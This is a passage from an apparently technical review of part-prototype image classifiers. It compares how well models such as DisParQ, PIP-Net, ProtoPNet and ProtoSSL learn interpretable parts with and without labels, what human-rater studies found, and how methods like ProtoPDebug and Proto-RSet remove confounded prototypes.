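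On birds, DisParQ's prototypes had a purity of 54.5%, compared with 37.3% for the label-free phase of PIP-Net on the same frozen backbone. On PartImageNet, DisParQ scored 16.3% for covering the same part in every image, which is low in absolute terms but higher than the 12.4% of the best label-free competitor, CFM. CFM learns its prototypes from a network trained on images and text.

Pardyl and colleagues also asked 120 people to judge prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM on photographs of birds, cars and the varied objects in PartImageNet. Participants rated how consistently each prototype showed the same part, then chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise a prototype guessed at random, participants recognised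 the prototype 59%, 47% and 37% of the time, respectively.

Participants also rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of the other two models. This is direct evidence of coherence, which part annotations measure only indirectly, but the task doesn't test relevance. The models also differ in many ways, and CFM did worst even though it too learns its prototypes without class labels. Omitting the labels therefore doesn't by itself make prototypes recognisable.

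### Adding the labels back

Pardyl and colleagues test the labels' effect more closely by scoring PIP-Net and ProtoQuant before and after their supervised phases. ProtoQuant is a prototype model that first learns a codebook of typical patch features and then a classifier. In the rows marked "frozen", the labels could change only the parts of the model above DINOv2. In the row marked "tuned", the backbone had been trained on the class labels before ProtoQuant learned its codebook. These are the results on PartImageNet in per cent, with accuracy measured by a linear classifier.

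| Model and backbone | Training | Accuracy | Purity on the object | Overlap with annotated parts | Same part in every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, frozen | Without labels | 76.9 | 68.5 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| PIP-Net, frozen | Labels added | 87.5 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 6.4 |
| ProtoQuant, frozen | Without labels | 85.2 | 82.1 | 33.7 | 7.3 |
| ProtoQuant, frozen | Labels added | 87.8 | 71.7 | 26.5 | 4.8 |
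| ProtoQuant, tuned | Codebook only | 89.1 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| DisParQ, frozen | Without labels | 89.2 | 81.5 | 35.9 | 16.3 |

Adding labels raised accuracy and lowered all three part scores in both models. Tuning the backbone lowered the part scores far more. ProtoQuant's overlap with the annotated parts fell from 33.7% to 9.3%, although accuracy rose by almost four points. This is consistent with the neural collapse argument, which predicts that training on class labels moves the different parts of an object together in latent space. Freezing the backbone prevents this because the distance between a crest patch and a twig patch stays the same as it was after pretraining.

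A retrieval test supports the same conclusion. It describes an annotated part in one photograph by the prototypes found there, then checks whether the closest match in another photograph is the same kind of part. ProtoQuant succeeded 79.2% of the time before it used labels and 62.6% afterwards. PIP-Net's rate hardly changed, falling from 66.6% to 65.4%. DisParQ scored 79.7%, barely better than ProtoQuant without labels.

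The pattern doesn't hold for every measure on birds. Class labels raised PIP-Net's purity from 37.3% to 47.0%, consistent with what Nauta and colleagues found, but barely changed ProtoQuant's. Distinguishing 200 kinds of bird may require finer parts than distinguishing a bird from a boat, so class labels may help more with learning parts on CUB-200-2011. PDiscoFormer, which learns its parts with class labels, located the annotated points on birds much more accurately than DisParQ, although it used larger images. With 16 parts, its average error was 2.87, compared with 9.36 for DisParQ.

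### A frozen backbone for camera traps

Other designs freeze the backbone but let class labels adjust the prototypes. In *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026) classify the sex of gazelles in photographs from automatic cameras, using only 1,109 training images. Males and females use different habitats at different times, so the background can reveal an animal's sex.

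The prototypes come from DINOv3, a newer transformer pretrained on unlabelled images. In each photograph, the software keeps the 30% of patches that receive the most attention in the network, which tend to lie on the animal. It groups these patches by similarity, clusters the groups from all photographs, and stores 96 typical groups as prototypes. Each prototype is a set of 4 to 12 patch vectors, so it can represent both horns. The vectors compete for patches in a new photograph, and a vector with no close match can be left unmatched, for example when an animal in profile shows only one horn.

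The steps up to this point use no sex labels. Training then uses them for ten passes through the images to adjust the patch vectors, the opt-out thresholds and the non-negative class weights. On 240 images from cameras kept out of training, the model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two sexes) of 0.878. An ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen features scored 0.891.

Most of the influential prototypes matched horns, necks or bodies, but three matched habitat, even though the search for prototypes had favoured patches on the animal. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues deleted these three and retrained the classifier briefly. Macro-F1 fell to 0.874, while accuracy rose from 0.879 to 0.882, a difference of about one image. They conclude that the model's decisions depend on anatomy. The deletion shows that the model didn't need those three prototypes, but the features of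 a horn patch may still contain information about the habitat around it.

Boneh Shitrit and colleagues also credit freezing with preventing overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of a small training set. This is plausible with so few images, but they didn't train a version with an unfrozen backbone for comparison, and the earlier models theirs outperformed used different features.

### Background that passes the test

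The gazelle model's habitat prototypes show a general limit of learning without labels. PIP-Net's alignment loss covers every position in the photograph, and the prototypes' shares at each position must add up to 1, so prototypes must cover leaves and sky as well as heads and wings. A twig that is recognisable in both views lowers the loss as much as a crest does. Nauta and colleagues mention that some of PIP-Net's prototypes represent tree leaves or human skin. DisParQ also divides the whole image, including the background, among its 16 prototypes.

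The scoring layer then learns its weights for these prototypes from class labels, so the ambiguity between crest and twig returns. If both prototypes have a presence of 1 in every training photograph of the crested species, weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all give a class score of 4 and the same loss. Gradient descent from equal starting weights would keep them equal.

Separate prototypes still help, because a person who sees the twig in the explanation can set its weight to zero, as researchers have done with unwanted prototypes in medical PIP-Nets. If one prototype merged the crest and the twig, this correction would also remove the crest.

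The choice of alterations also biases what a network learns. Strong colour changes train it to ignore colour, even though colour is often a good basis for identifying a bird. DisParQ's paired views have the same colours and differ only in rotation, position and scale. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the term that makes the prototype maps agree between these views, purity on PartImageNet fell by 4.8 points and the score for matching the same part fell by 2.1. Removing the term that favours smooth areas, which assumes that neighbouring patches with similar features belong together, had a larger effect, lowering the two scores by 7.0 and 7.9 points.

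Pretraining also influences which parts a model can find. ProtoQuant's label-free codebook overlapped with the annotated parts by 34.0% on a small DINOv2 backbone but by only 23.3% on DeiT, a transformer of similar size pretrained on ImageNet's class labels. Class labels used in pretraining can therefore affect a model even if its own training uses none. Pardyl and colleagues warn that DisParQ passes on its backbone's biases, and that visually coherent prototypes may still represent spurious correlations.

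The subject of the pretraining images also matters. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) built prototypes for images of the digestive tract from two frozen versions of the same transformer, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on endoscopy images. It grouped the patches by class before clustering them, so the prototypes depended on class labels. With endoscopy pretraining, rules based on a few prototypes performed nearly as well as trained classifiers that used the same features. The gap was wider with ImageNet pretraining when all kinds of abnormality were combined into a single class.

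## Studies with human participants

Part annotations and distance formulas are only substitutes for human judgement. Researchers can also test the explanations on people. Some studies ask participants whether a prototype looks like the patch it matched. Others ask them to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, or to predict which class the model will choose. Participants who succeed at one of these tasks may fail at another. For example, someone can agree that two red heads look alike without knowing whether the model named the right woodpecker.

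### Whether a prototype looks like its match

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had participants rate how similar prototypes were to the regions they matched, and found a gap between human judgements and the models'. Davoodi and colleagues measured this gap for more models in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They tested six part-prototype models with the same backbone (ResNet-18) on birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives from ImageNet. For comparison, they added ACE, which cuts photographs into segments and groups similar ones but is not a classifier.

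The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each had to get a perfect score on a qualification test, and two of every ten questions had known answers, which helped exclude careless workers. Davoodi and colleagues also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangle with an outline around only the area where the similarity map exceeded 70%.

In one experiment, workers compared two prototypes from different models and chose the one whose highlighted region showed an identifying part of the subject and nothing else. In another, they compared two matches, each consisting of a prototype and the region it matched, and chose the one whose two regions were conceptually similar. In both experiments, they could also answer "both" or "none". The first experiment produced 1,304 comparisons and the second produced 1,984. The table gives the percentages of prototypes and matches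 that workers accepted.

| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

Workers accepted most of the prototypes when these were shown alone, but for every method they accepted fewer than half of the matches. The matches involved the most important prototypes for each image, so prototypes that hardly affected the decision do not explain the low rates. Errors in the display may explain some of them.

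The workers' ranking of the models differs from the one that part annotations give. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, TesNet's prototypes scored far higher on consistency than ProtoPNet's, but workers accepted the two models' matches about equally often. When they had to choose between a match from each, they chose ProtoPNet's 50.4% of the time. The backbones were different, and the consistency score does not depend on whether two patches look alike. SPARROW adds terms to ProtoPNet's loss to make the prototypes more coherent, yet workers accepted its prototypes and its matches less often than ProtoPNet's.

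The experiment with car patches showed that a model can be accurate even when its prototypes don't look like the image regions they match. On the ImageNet photographs, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with only seven prototypes, although these looked very different from the regions they matched.

The experiment on single prototypes provides little evidence about whether a prototype is relevant to a species. Workers had to imagine someone pointing to the highlighted region as the reason why the picture shows a bird, a car or a lion. They could accept a bird's head as such a reason without knowing whether the head distinguishes a clay-coloured sparrow from a Brewer's sparrow, which few people know. TesNet's 95% means that its prototypes nearly always show a recognisable part of the subject and not the background.

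Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *This Looks Like Those* that a person who sees a single prototype patch may not know whether the network compares colours or shapes. In their ProtoConcepts method, a prototype is a ball in latent space instead of a single vector. All training patches inside the ball have the same similarity to the prototype, so the display can show several of them. If they are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the prototype probably represents the colour.

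### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A person who relies on a classifier needs to notice when it is wrong. In studies with nearly 1,000 participants, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people do this. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM and BagNet, two methods that mark important regions of an image with a heatmap.

In Kim and colleagues' agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and reported how confident they were in the prediction. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The researchers call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to believe a claim when shown something that seems to support it. Prototype displays make this easy. For example, if the network mistakes a red-bellied woodpecker for a red-cockaded one, the display shows the closest matches between the photograph and the red-cockaded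 prototypes. These matches will often look reasonable because the two species are similar, and the viewer doesn't see the matches for the correct species, which might look better.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four predictions side by side and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Accuracy was only 40% in the example that the paper highlights, compared with 25% for guessing. This is what one would expect if participants recognised the right answer one time in five and guessed the rest of the time.

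The explanations in these tasks were simpler than those the models produce. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matches without most of the technical details. ProtoTree's decisions can take ten steps through a tree with 511 decision nodes. This overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. Davoodi and colleagues object that hiding the similarity scores and separating the prototypes by class misrepresents how these models decide. They also consider graded ratings unreliable because people interpret the grades differently. These objections limit what the results show about ProtoPNet in particular, but a more complete display would be harder to read.

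Participants liked having explanations even though these helped them little. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate by 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar agreement task to test a method that adds prototypes to an ordinary trained classifier. The method multiplies the classifier's feature vectors by an invertible matrix and the weights of the last layer by the inverse, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Training adjusts only this matrix, to make each entry of the new vectors respond to a separate pattern. Training images, usually five, illustrate each entry. For each dataset, 60 people recruited through the Clickworker platform answered 20 questions for €2.

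Participants chose one of four answers, from fairly confident that the model was right to fairly confident that it was wrong. Borycki and colleagues report how often participants recognised right predictions and how often they recognised wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions that participants accepted, which is 100% minus the second figure.

| Method and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
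|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, birds | 61.1 | 70.6 | −9.5 |
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7 | 57.3 | 23.4 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7 | 55.3 | 8.4 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2 | 44.7 | 15.5 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |

Only the EPIC rows are certainly new results. Borycki and colleagues mark the ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM rows with an asterisk but don't explain it. Those figures probably come from Kim and colleagues, who tested both methods with a task of this kind. The figures for InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method, have no asterisk but probably also come from elsewhere. EPIC's standard deviations are those of individual yes-or-no answers, such as 0.48 for an average of 0.637. InfoDisent's are between 0.09 and 0.13, so somebody must have averaged the answers first, for example by participant.

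The methods can therefore be compared only loosely, but each row can be read on its own. People shown EPIC's explanations of bird photographs accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. If half of the predictions had been wrong, participants would have judged only 45% of all predictions correctly, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even ProtoPNet's difference of 19.6 points is of little practical use. Suppose a ProtoPNet classifies 80 of 100 birds correctly, about what Chen and colleagues reported for their best versions. At the rates in the table, a person would accept about 59 of the 80 correct predictions and 11 of the 20 wrong ones. The accepted predictions would be correct 85% of the time, up from 80%, but the person would reject 21 correct predictions to catch 9 wrong ones. The person would therefore judge 68 of the 100 predictions correctly, while someone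 who accepted every prediction would judge 80 correctly.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands how a model decides should be able to predict its choices, including its mistakes. Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten strongest prototypes for an image and the regions they matched. They labelled each prototype with its class number and its strength relative to the strongest match. Over 607 explanations, workers correctly predicted the model's choice 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet, 89.9% for Deformable ProtoPNet, 85.4% for SPARROW and 48.8% for ProtoPool. ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, so the display listed three class numbers beside each prototype.

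Workers could get these high scores without any visual understanding. The instructions explained that the model's choice depends on how similar and how frequent a class's prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes had the number 12, a worker could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. People can evidently follow the last layer's sum when the display lists its largest terms, but this does not show that they know what the prototypes represent.

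The test also left out the harder cases, because Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for only 39%.

Borycki and colleagues set a task that depends more on the pictures. Participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and had to say which class the model had chosen. Guessing would be right half the time. With EPIC, participants were right 55.0% of the time on birds and 56.8% on ImageNet. Both results differ significantly from guessing, but people would average 55% if they knew the answer one time in ten and guessed the rest.

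For birds, Borycki and colleagues also list 51.5% for ProtoPNet, 60.0% for PIP-Net, 62.1% for ProtoConcepts, 64.7% for InfoDisent and 67.9% for LucidPPN, another prototype model. These figures, too, probably come from earlier studies. ProtoPNet's rate did not differ significantly from guessing. If the ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts figures come from comparable tests, the gap between them supports the argument of Ma and colleagues that several patches make a prototype's meaning clearer than one.

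People predicted ProtoPNet's choice 96% of the time in one study and 51.5% in another. In the first, they were shown which class each prototype supports and how strongly, while in the second they had to judge two sets of matches themselves.

A small change in the task can also make a new method look better than it is. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that creates prototypes with an image generator when the training images are unavailable. On ImageNet, it lists accuracies of 73% for ProDG, 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent. But the ProDG participants chose which of two explanations better matched the image, one based on strongly activated classes and the other on random classes. A random class is usually easier to reject than the model's second choice, so the 73% is not evidence that ProDG's prototypes are clearer.

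When participants ranked the three methods directly, the average ranks were much closer, at 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. The paper reports a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but not between ProDG and EPIC. These statements cannot both be correct, because the test applies the same threshold to every gap and the gap between ProDG and EPIC is larger.

### Heart recordings judged by medical students

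Most people cannot judge whether a feature is a good reason for identifying a species or diagnosing a disease. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and recruited participants with relevant training. They also compared prototypes learned from unlabelled data with prototypes trained end to end on labels.

ProtoSSL first trains an encoder and 1,000 prototypes on a large collection of ECGs without using diagnoses. The model describes each recording by its similarities to the prototypes. The loss is lower when two recordings from the same patient have similar descriptions and recordings from different patients have different ones. A second loss term keeps the prototypes apart.

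Labels come in when Song and colleagues apply the prototypes to a new dataset. For every prototype and diagnosis, they calculate

q = (mean similarity with the diagnosis − mean similarity without it) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation combines the spread in the two groups. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, q is 2. An algorithm then gives each diagnosis 14 prototypes so that the sum of these scores is as large as possible and no prototype serves two diagnoses. Projection then ties each prototype to a one-second segment from a recording with its diagnosis, and a simple classifier learns the weights.

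The students judged explanations for PTB-XL, a dataset with 71 labels. The algorithm had to assign 14 prototypes to each label, 994 of the 1,000 in total. The labels therefore determined which diagnosis each prototype represented but eliminated hardly any prototypes.

The raters were seven final-year medical students at one US university, with formal training in reading ECGs. Each judged the same 20 cases, five for each of four diagnoses: a heart attack affecting the front wall, a block in the right branch of the heart's conduction system, a block in the left branch, and premature beats from the lower chambers. Song and colleagues used only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They did not tell the students which model was which, and randomly swapped the labels "A" and "B" from case to case.

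For each case, the students first judged whether each model's prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, and then whether it convincingly matched the test recording. The table gives the percentages of "yes" answers.

| Question | ProtoSSL | Trained end to end on labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4 | 66.4 | 25.0 (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Convincing match? | 82.9 | 67.9 | 15.0 (5.0 to 25.0) |

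The p-value was 0.0156 for both questions. With seven students, this is the smallest value the test can give (2/2⁷), and it occurs only if all seven favoured the same model. So every student accepted more prototypes and more matches from ProtoSSL than from the other model. They agreed much less about individual cases, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one heart attack case, all seven accepted ProtoSSL's prototype and five accepted the other model's, but six accepted ProtoSSL's match and all seven accepted the other model's.

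The label-trained model nevertheless predicted better. On PTB-XL, its AUROC averaged 0.900 over the diagnoses, compared with 0.881 for ProtoSSL. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a recording with a diagnosis above one without it. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the diagnoses, even if those patterns are not typical examples. ProtoSSL reached 0.911 after further training on the labels, but the students did not judge that version, so it is unknown whether its prototypes would have been as popular.

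The students may not have preferred ProtoSSL's prototypes only because they were learned without labels. ProtoSSL was trained on a large additional collection of ECGs, while the other model was trained only on PTB-XL. Song and colleagues also trained prototypes with labels on the larger collection. These predicted worse than ProtoSSL's, but the students did not rate them. In DisParQ's user study, people also recognised prototypes learned without class labels more reliably than PIP-Net's, but the models differed in other ways.

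Song and colleagues excluded recordings in which other findings could obscure the main pattern, so the selection favours clear examples. The intervals in the table reflect differences between students but not between cases, so another set of 20 recordings could give a different result. As Song and colleagues note, cardiologists might also judge differently from students, who may prefer the textbook appearance of a disease.

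The study could not test for confirmation bias because both models were right in every case, so a student who accepted every match would never have endorsed a wrong diagnosis. Song and colleagues leave wrong and ambiguous cases, and the effect on clinical decisions, to future work.

The ratings don't establish faithfulness either. The students judged the shape of the heartbeat in the highlighted second, not its effect on the prediction.

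## What a little feedback on explanations changes

The people in these studies judged prototypes without changing them. Other researchers use such judgements to correct a model, then compare it with a model trained on class labels alone. The difference shows how much the lack of explanation labels hurts the model. In theory, one labelled example per concept can resolve an ambiguity that class labels leave open, so even a little feedback might help a lot.

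### Marking prototypes to forget or keep

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, a method that lets people correct a ProtoPNet by judging its prototypes. It shows a person the training images that match each prototype most strongly. If a match is on a confounder, the person marks it, and the software cuts out that patch, passes it through the backbone and stores the result as a forbidden patch, either for one class or for all. The person can also mark good matches as patches to keep.

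Training then continues with two extra terms:

L = L_ProtoPNet + λ_f L_forget + λ_r L_remember

- **L_forget** is the largest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch forbidden for that class, averaged over the classes.
- **L_remember** is minus the smallest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch to keep for that class, averaged over the classes.

The crest network and the twig network had equal losses on every training photograph, and more photographs of the same kind would not have separated them. The forgetting term separates them once a person marks the twig in a single photograph. The twig prototype matches the forbidden patch perfectly, so its similarity to the patch is about 9.21. The crest prototype's similarity to the patch is only 0.41 if the squared distance between them is 2. With two classes and λ_f = 100, the value Bontempelli and colleagues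 used for birds, the term adds 461 to the twig network's loss and 20 to the crest network's.

The remembering term is cruder. It raises the smallest similarity, so it is lowest when every prototype of a class matches every patch to keep. If a person approved both a crest and a wing, the term would pull each prototype towards both, which discourages different prototypes from representing different parts.

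Deleting the twig prototype would be simpler but less reliable. If training continued, another prototype could move to the twig. If the other prototypes stayed fixed, they might be too poor to replace it, because training does little to improve them when a strong confounder already predicts the class.

### Planted squares and real backgrounds

Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on photographs of five bird species. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. ProtoPDebug received three marked examples, one for each colour. For comparison, other networks used the loss term from *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which penalises matches outside a region that somebody has marked in each image.

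All the networks scored nearly perfectly on the training photographs. On the test photographs, plain ProtoPNet did much worse than a ProtoPNet trained without the squares, while ProtoPDebug did about as well as that clean version. Marking three regions did not improve on plain ProtoPNet, and even marking regions for every training photograph did not bring it up to the clean version's level. Unlike a marked region, which applies to only one photograph, a forbidden patch applies wherever something similar appears.

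The squares are an easy case for forbidden patches because squares of one colour look the same in every photograph. The comparison may also disadvantage the region method, since Bontempelli and colleagues kept the weight that Barnett and colleagues had chosen for mammograms. They tried other weights, but the results were inconsistent.

For a second test with real backgrounds, which vary more, Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species for which ProtoPNet relied especially heavily on the background. In each round, ten people without special training looked at the five strongest matches of every prototype and decided whether each patch showed part of the bird or only background. A patch counted as a confounder if at least eight of them saw only background. They agreed 96% of the time and took about six seconds per patch, or five minutes for all ten prototypes.

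After two rounds of corrections, the average F1 score on test photographs rose from 0.56 to 0.69. The gain was 0.26 for two of the species but only 0.01 for another. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose to 0.90. The paper gives 0.68 as the starting value, but its figures for the ten prototypes average 0.72, so the gain was 18 percentage points, not the 22 it reports. The gains would probably be smaller for typical species, because these five had the most to correct.

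The third test was to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where classifiers often rely on text in the image or traces of the equipment. Bontempelli and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, and three corrections raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. In the first version of the paper, they list 250 positive and 7,390 negative training images, and 597 positive and 1,147 negative test images from other collections. If the F1 score is for the positive class, a classifier that called every test image positive would score 0.51. The corrected network was therefore much better than the original but still weak.

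### A radiologist's marks on 30 mammograms

Marked regions are more useful when no single patch can represent what the network should ignore. Barnett and colleagues wanted to classify the edges of breast masses, which help radiologists decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. They first trained a plain ProtoPNet. It had high validation accuracy, but it matched regions that were medically irrelevant to the edge of the mass.

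IAIA-BL adds information about location. The dataset contained 1,136 images from 484 patients, of which 516 belonged to the three edge types that the model learned: spiculated, indistinct and circumscribed. In 30 images, a radiologist marked the parts of the edge that identify its type. Let m be a mask that is 0 at these marked pixels and 1 everywhere else. For each annotated image, the extra loss is

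sum over prototypes of the right class of ‖m × map‖ + sum over other prototypes of ‖map‖

where "map" is the prototype's similarity map. In the first sum, the software enlarges the map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the mask pixel by pixel, so only similarity outside the marked region adds to the loss. The second sum penalises prototypes of the wrong class for any similarity, wherever it occurs.

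To measure the effect, Barnett and colleagues defined *activation precision*, the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the marked region:

activation precision = (highlighted pixels in the marked region) / (all highlighted pixels)

The highlighted pixels are the 5% with the highest values in the map. If 2,500 pixels are highlighted and 1,500 of them lie in the region, the score is 0.6. A map placed at random would have an average score equal to the fraction of the image the region covers, so the same score is further above chance when the region is small.

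Barnett and colleagues report that the extra loss improved both the predictions and the explanations. IAIA-BL was more likely to highlight the lesion, and less likely to highlight the healthy tissue around it, than Grad-CAM and a related heatmap method applied to an ordinary network. They observed no drop in accuracy in classifying the edges compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data. But the test set had only 78 images, so the comparison could have missed a true difference of a few percentage points.

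In addition to the feedback on the 30 images, radiologists had drawn a rectangle around the mass in every image, and the extra loss also penalised activation outside these rectangles. Each training batch combined 75 images annotated only with rectangles and 10 with fine marks. IAIA-BL also replaces ProtoPNet's maximum over patches with the average of the 5% most similar patches, which Barnett and colleagues say increased performance dramatically. A comparison with the original ProtoPNet therefore reflects both the annotations and the new average.

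Activation precision also resembles the loss term, because both depend on where the similarity map is high. A better score on new images shows that the network learned to place its matches on the lesion, but those matches may still depend on the surrounding tissue, because each feature vector also contains information from it.

### Switching prototypes off

A person can correct PIP-Net without further training by setting a prototype's class weights to zero, which switches that prototype off. Baniecki and Biecek name dermatology and radiology among the fields where researchers have applied prototype networks in the hope of correcting them in this or other ways.

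Suppose a skin-lesion model has learned that photographs with ink marks usually show benign lesions. Its ink prototype has a weight of 6 for "benign", and its irregular-border prototype has a weight of 5 for "malignant". If a photograph shows both features, the benign score is 6 and the malignant score is 5, so the model classifies the lesion as benign. Switching off the ink prototype lowers the benign score to 0, and the model then classifies the lesion as malignant.

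The ink prototype still competes for patches after it has lost its weights. If it takes nearly the whole share of an ink patch, it leaves little for the others. Another prototype then can't take over the ink, though one could if the ink prototype were removed altogether and the network retrained.

The correction can work only if the model has learned something else that predicts the class, as the gazelle model had. If ink had been the model's only evidence for "benign", switching it off would have left benign lesions with a score of zero.

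### Splitting a mixed prototype

Switching off doesn't suit a prototype that matches both ink and regular borders. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, let users split such prototypes. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts from a trained PIP-Net:

1. The software copies the chosen prototype, together with its class weights.
2. The user labels its strongest patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
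3. Training changes only the original and the copy, so that one matches A and the other matches B.
4. The weights of the two prototypes start again from random values and train for one pass through the images.

In the third step, a patch of concept A adds −log(p) to the loss, where p is the original prototype's share of that patch. A patch of concept B adds the same term, but with p as the copy's share. Since the shares add up to 1, a patch that moves to one prototype leaves the other. For patches that belong to neither concept, the loss penalises both prototypes if their shares exceed about 0.095, which prevents them from spreading to the rest of the image.

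Michalski and colleagues tested the method with 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. To save time, they used an algorithm to select the ten prototypes per dataset whose patches formed the most clearly separate groups. Participants decided whether each prototype was inconsistent and, if it was, labelled its patches. They then judged the new prototypes.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
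| Prototypes judged inconsistent (%) | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Split prototypes judged more consistent (%) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement between users on the labels (%) | 89 | 87 | 50 |
| Agreement between users and the algorithm (%) | 92 | 78 | 54 |
| Average time (minutes and seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

People could thus repair prototypes in a few minutes without class labels for the parts. Participants saw only prototypes that the algorithm had flagged, so the first row does not mean that nine in ten PIP-Net prototypes for birds are inconsistent. The second row may be too favourable, because participants judged splits they had just made. There was also no control group judging random splits, even though dividing almost any mixed collection in two makes each half less varied.

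According to Michalski and colleagues, agreement on pets was low for a different reason. Some of those prototypes may have contained more than two concepts, so people had to choose which two to separate. As a result, a prototype that one person finds consistent may still seem mixed to another.

When the algorithm split prototypes without user input, the purity of the ten bird prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The paper compares these purity values with those of entire networks, which is misleading because its values cover only the ten selected prototypes. On the synthetic FunnyBirds dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, so the method may not suit a network with many mixed prototypes.

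Splitting makes prototypes more coherent but not more relevant, because the last step can still give weight to a twig prototype that has been separated from a crest.

### Many models with nearly the same loss

If class labels leave several explanations open, many different models should have almost the same loss. The set of all models whose loss is below a chosen limit is called a *Rashomon set*. Finding all such ProtoPNets is impossible in practice, so *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* presents Proto-RSet, a method that keeps a trained network's backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the last-layer weights. Each prototype has a single weight, for its own class.

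Let w be the list of weights, w* the best list and θ the limit on the loss. In most of the experiments, θ is 10% above the lowest loss. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights with L(w) ≤ θ then form an ellipsoid around w*. It is long in directions where the loss hardly changes and short where it rises quickly. To remove a prototype, the software looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it reports that removal would raise the loss above the limit.

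The crest and the twig show why the ellipsoid can be long. Suppose both have the same similarity in every training photograph, and the best weights are 2 and 2. The class score depends only on their sum, so H has the form

H = h × [1 1; 1 1]

for some positive number h. Changing the weights to 4 and 0 removes the twig, and the formula gives an increase in loss of ½ h(2 − 2)² = 0. A small penalty on large weights would add about 0.0001. Setting the twig's weight to zero without raising the crest's gives ½ h(0 − 2)² = 2h. Proto-RSet makes this kind of adjustment automatically. In one trained network, the weight of another prototype roughly doubled after the removal of the first, although the two looked fairly different.

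In all 18 combinations of three datasets and six backbones, removing up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes left test accuracy the same or slightly higher. This is direct evidence that accuracy doesn't determine which prototypes a network uses. A person looking at one of these models sees only one of many explanations that fit the labels about equally well.

The experiments keep the backbone and the prototypes fixed, so they don't measure how much the meaning of an individual prototype could vary. Letting the backbone and prototypes vary too could only add models to the set, so the full set is at least as large as the one found, apart from errors in the approximation.

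A user study tested whether people can use this freedom to remove confounders. The training photographs of 100 bird species contained coloured squares, and the network trained on them had 1,509 prototypes. The analysis included 31 of 51 participants and excluded those who had found almost none of the clearly confounded prototypes or had removed too many others. The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average in 33.6 minutes. The table compares four ways of carrying out these removals.

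| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

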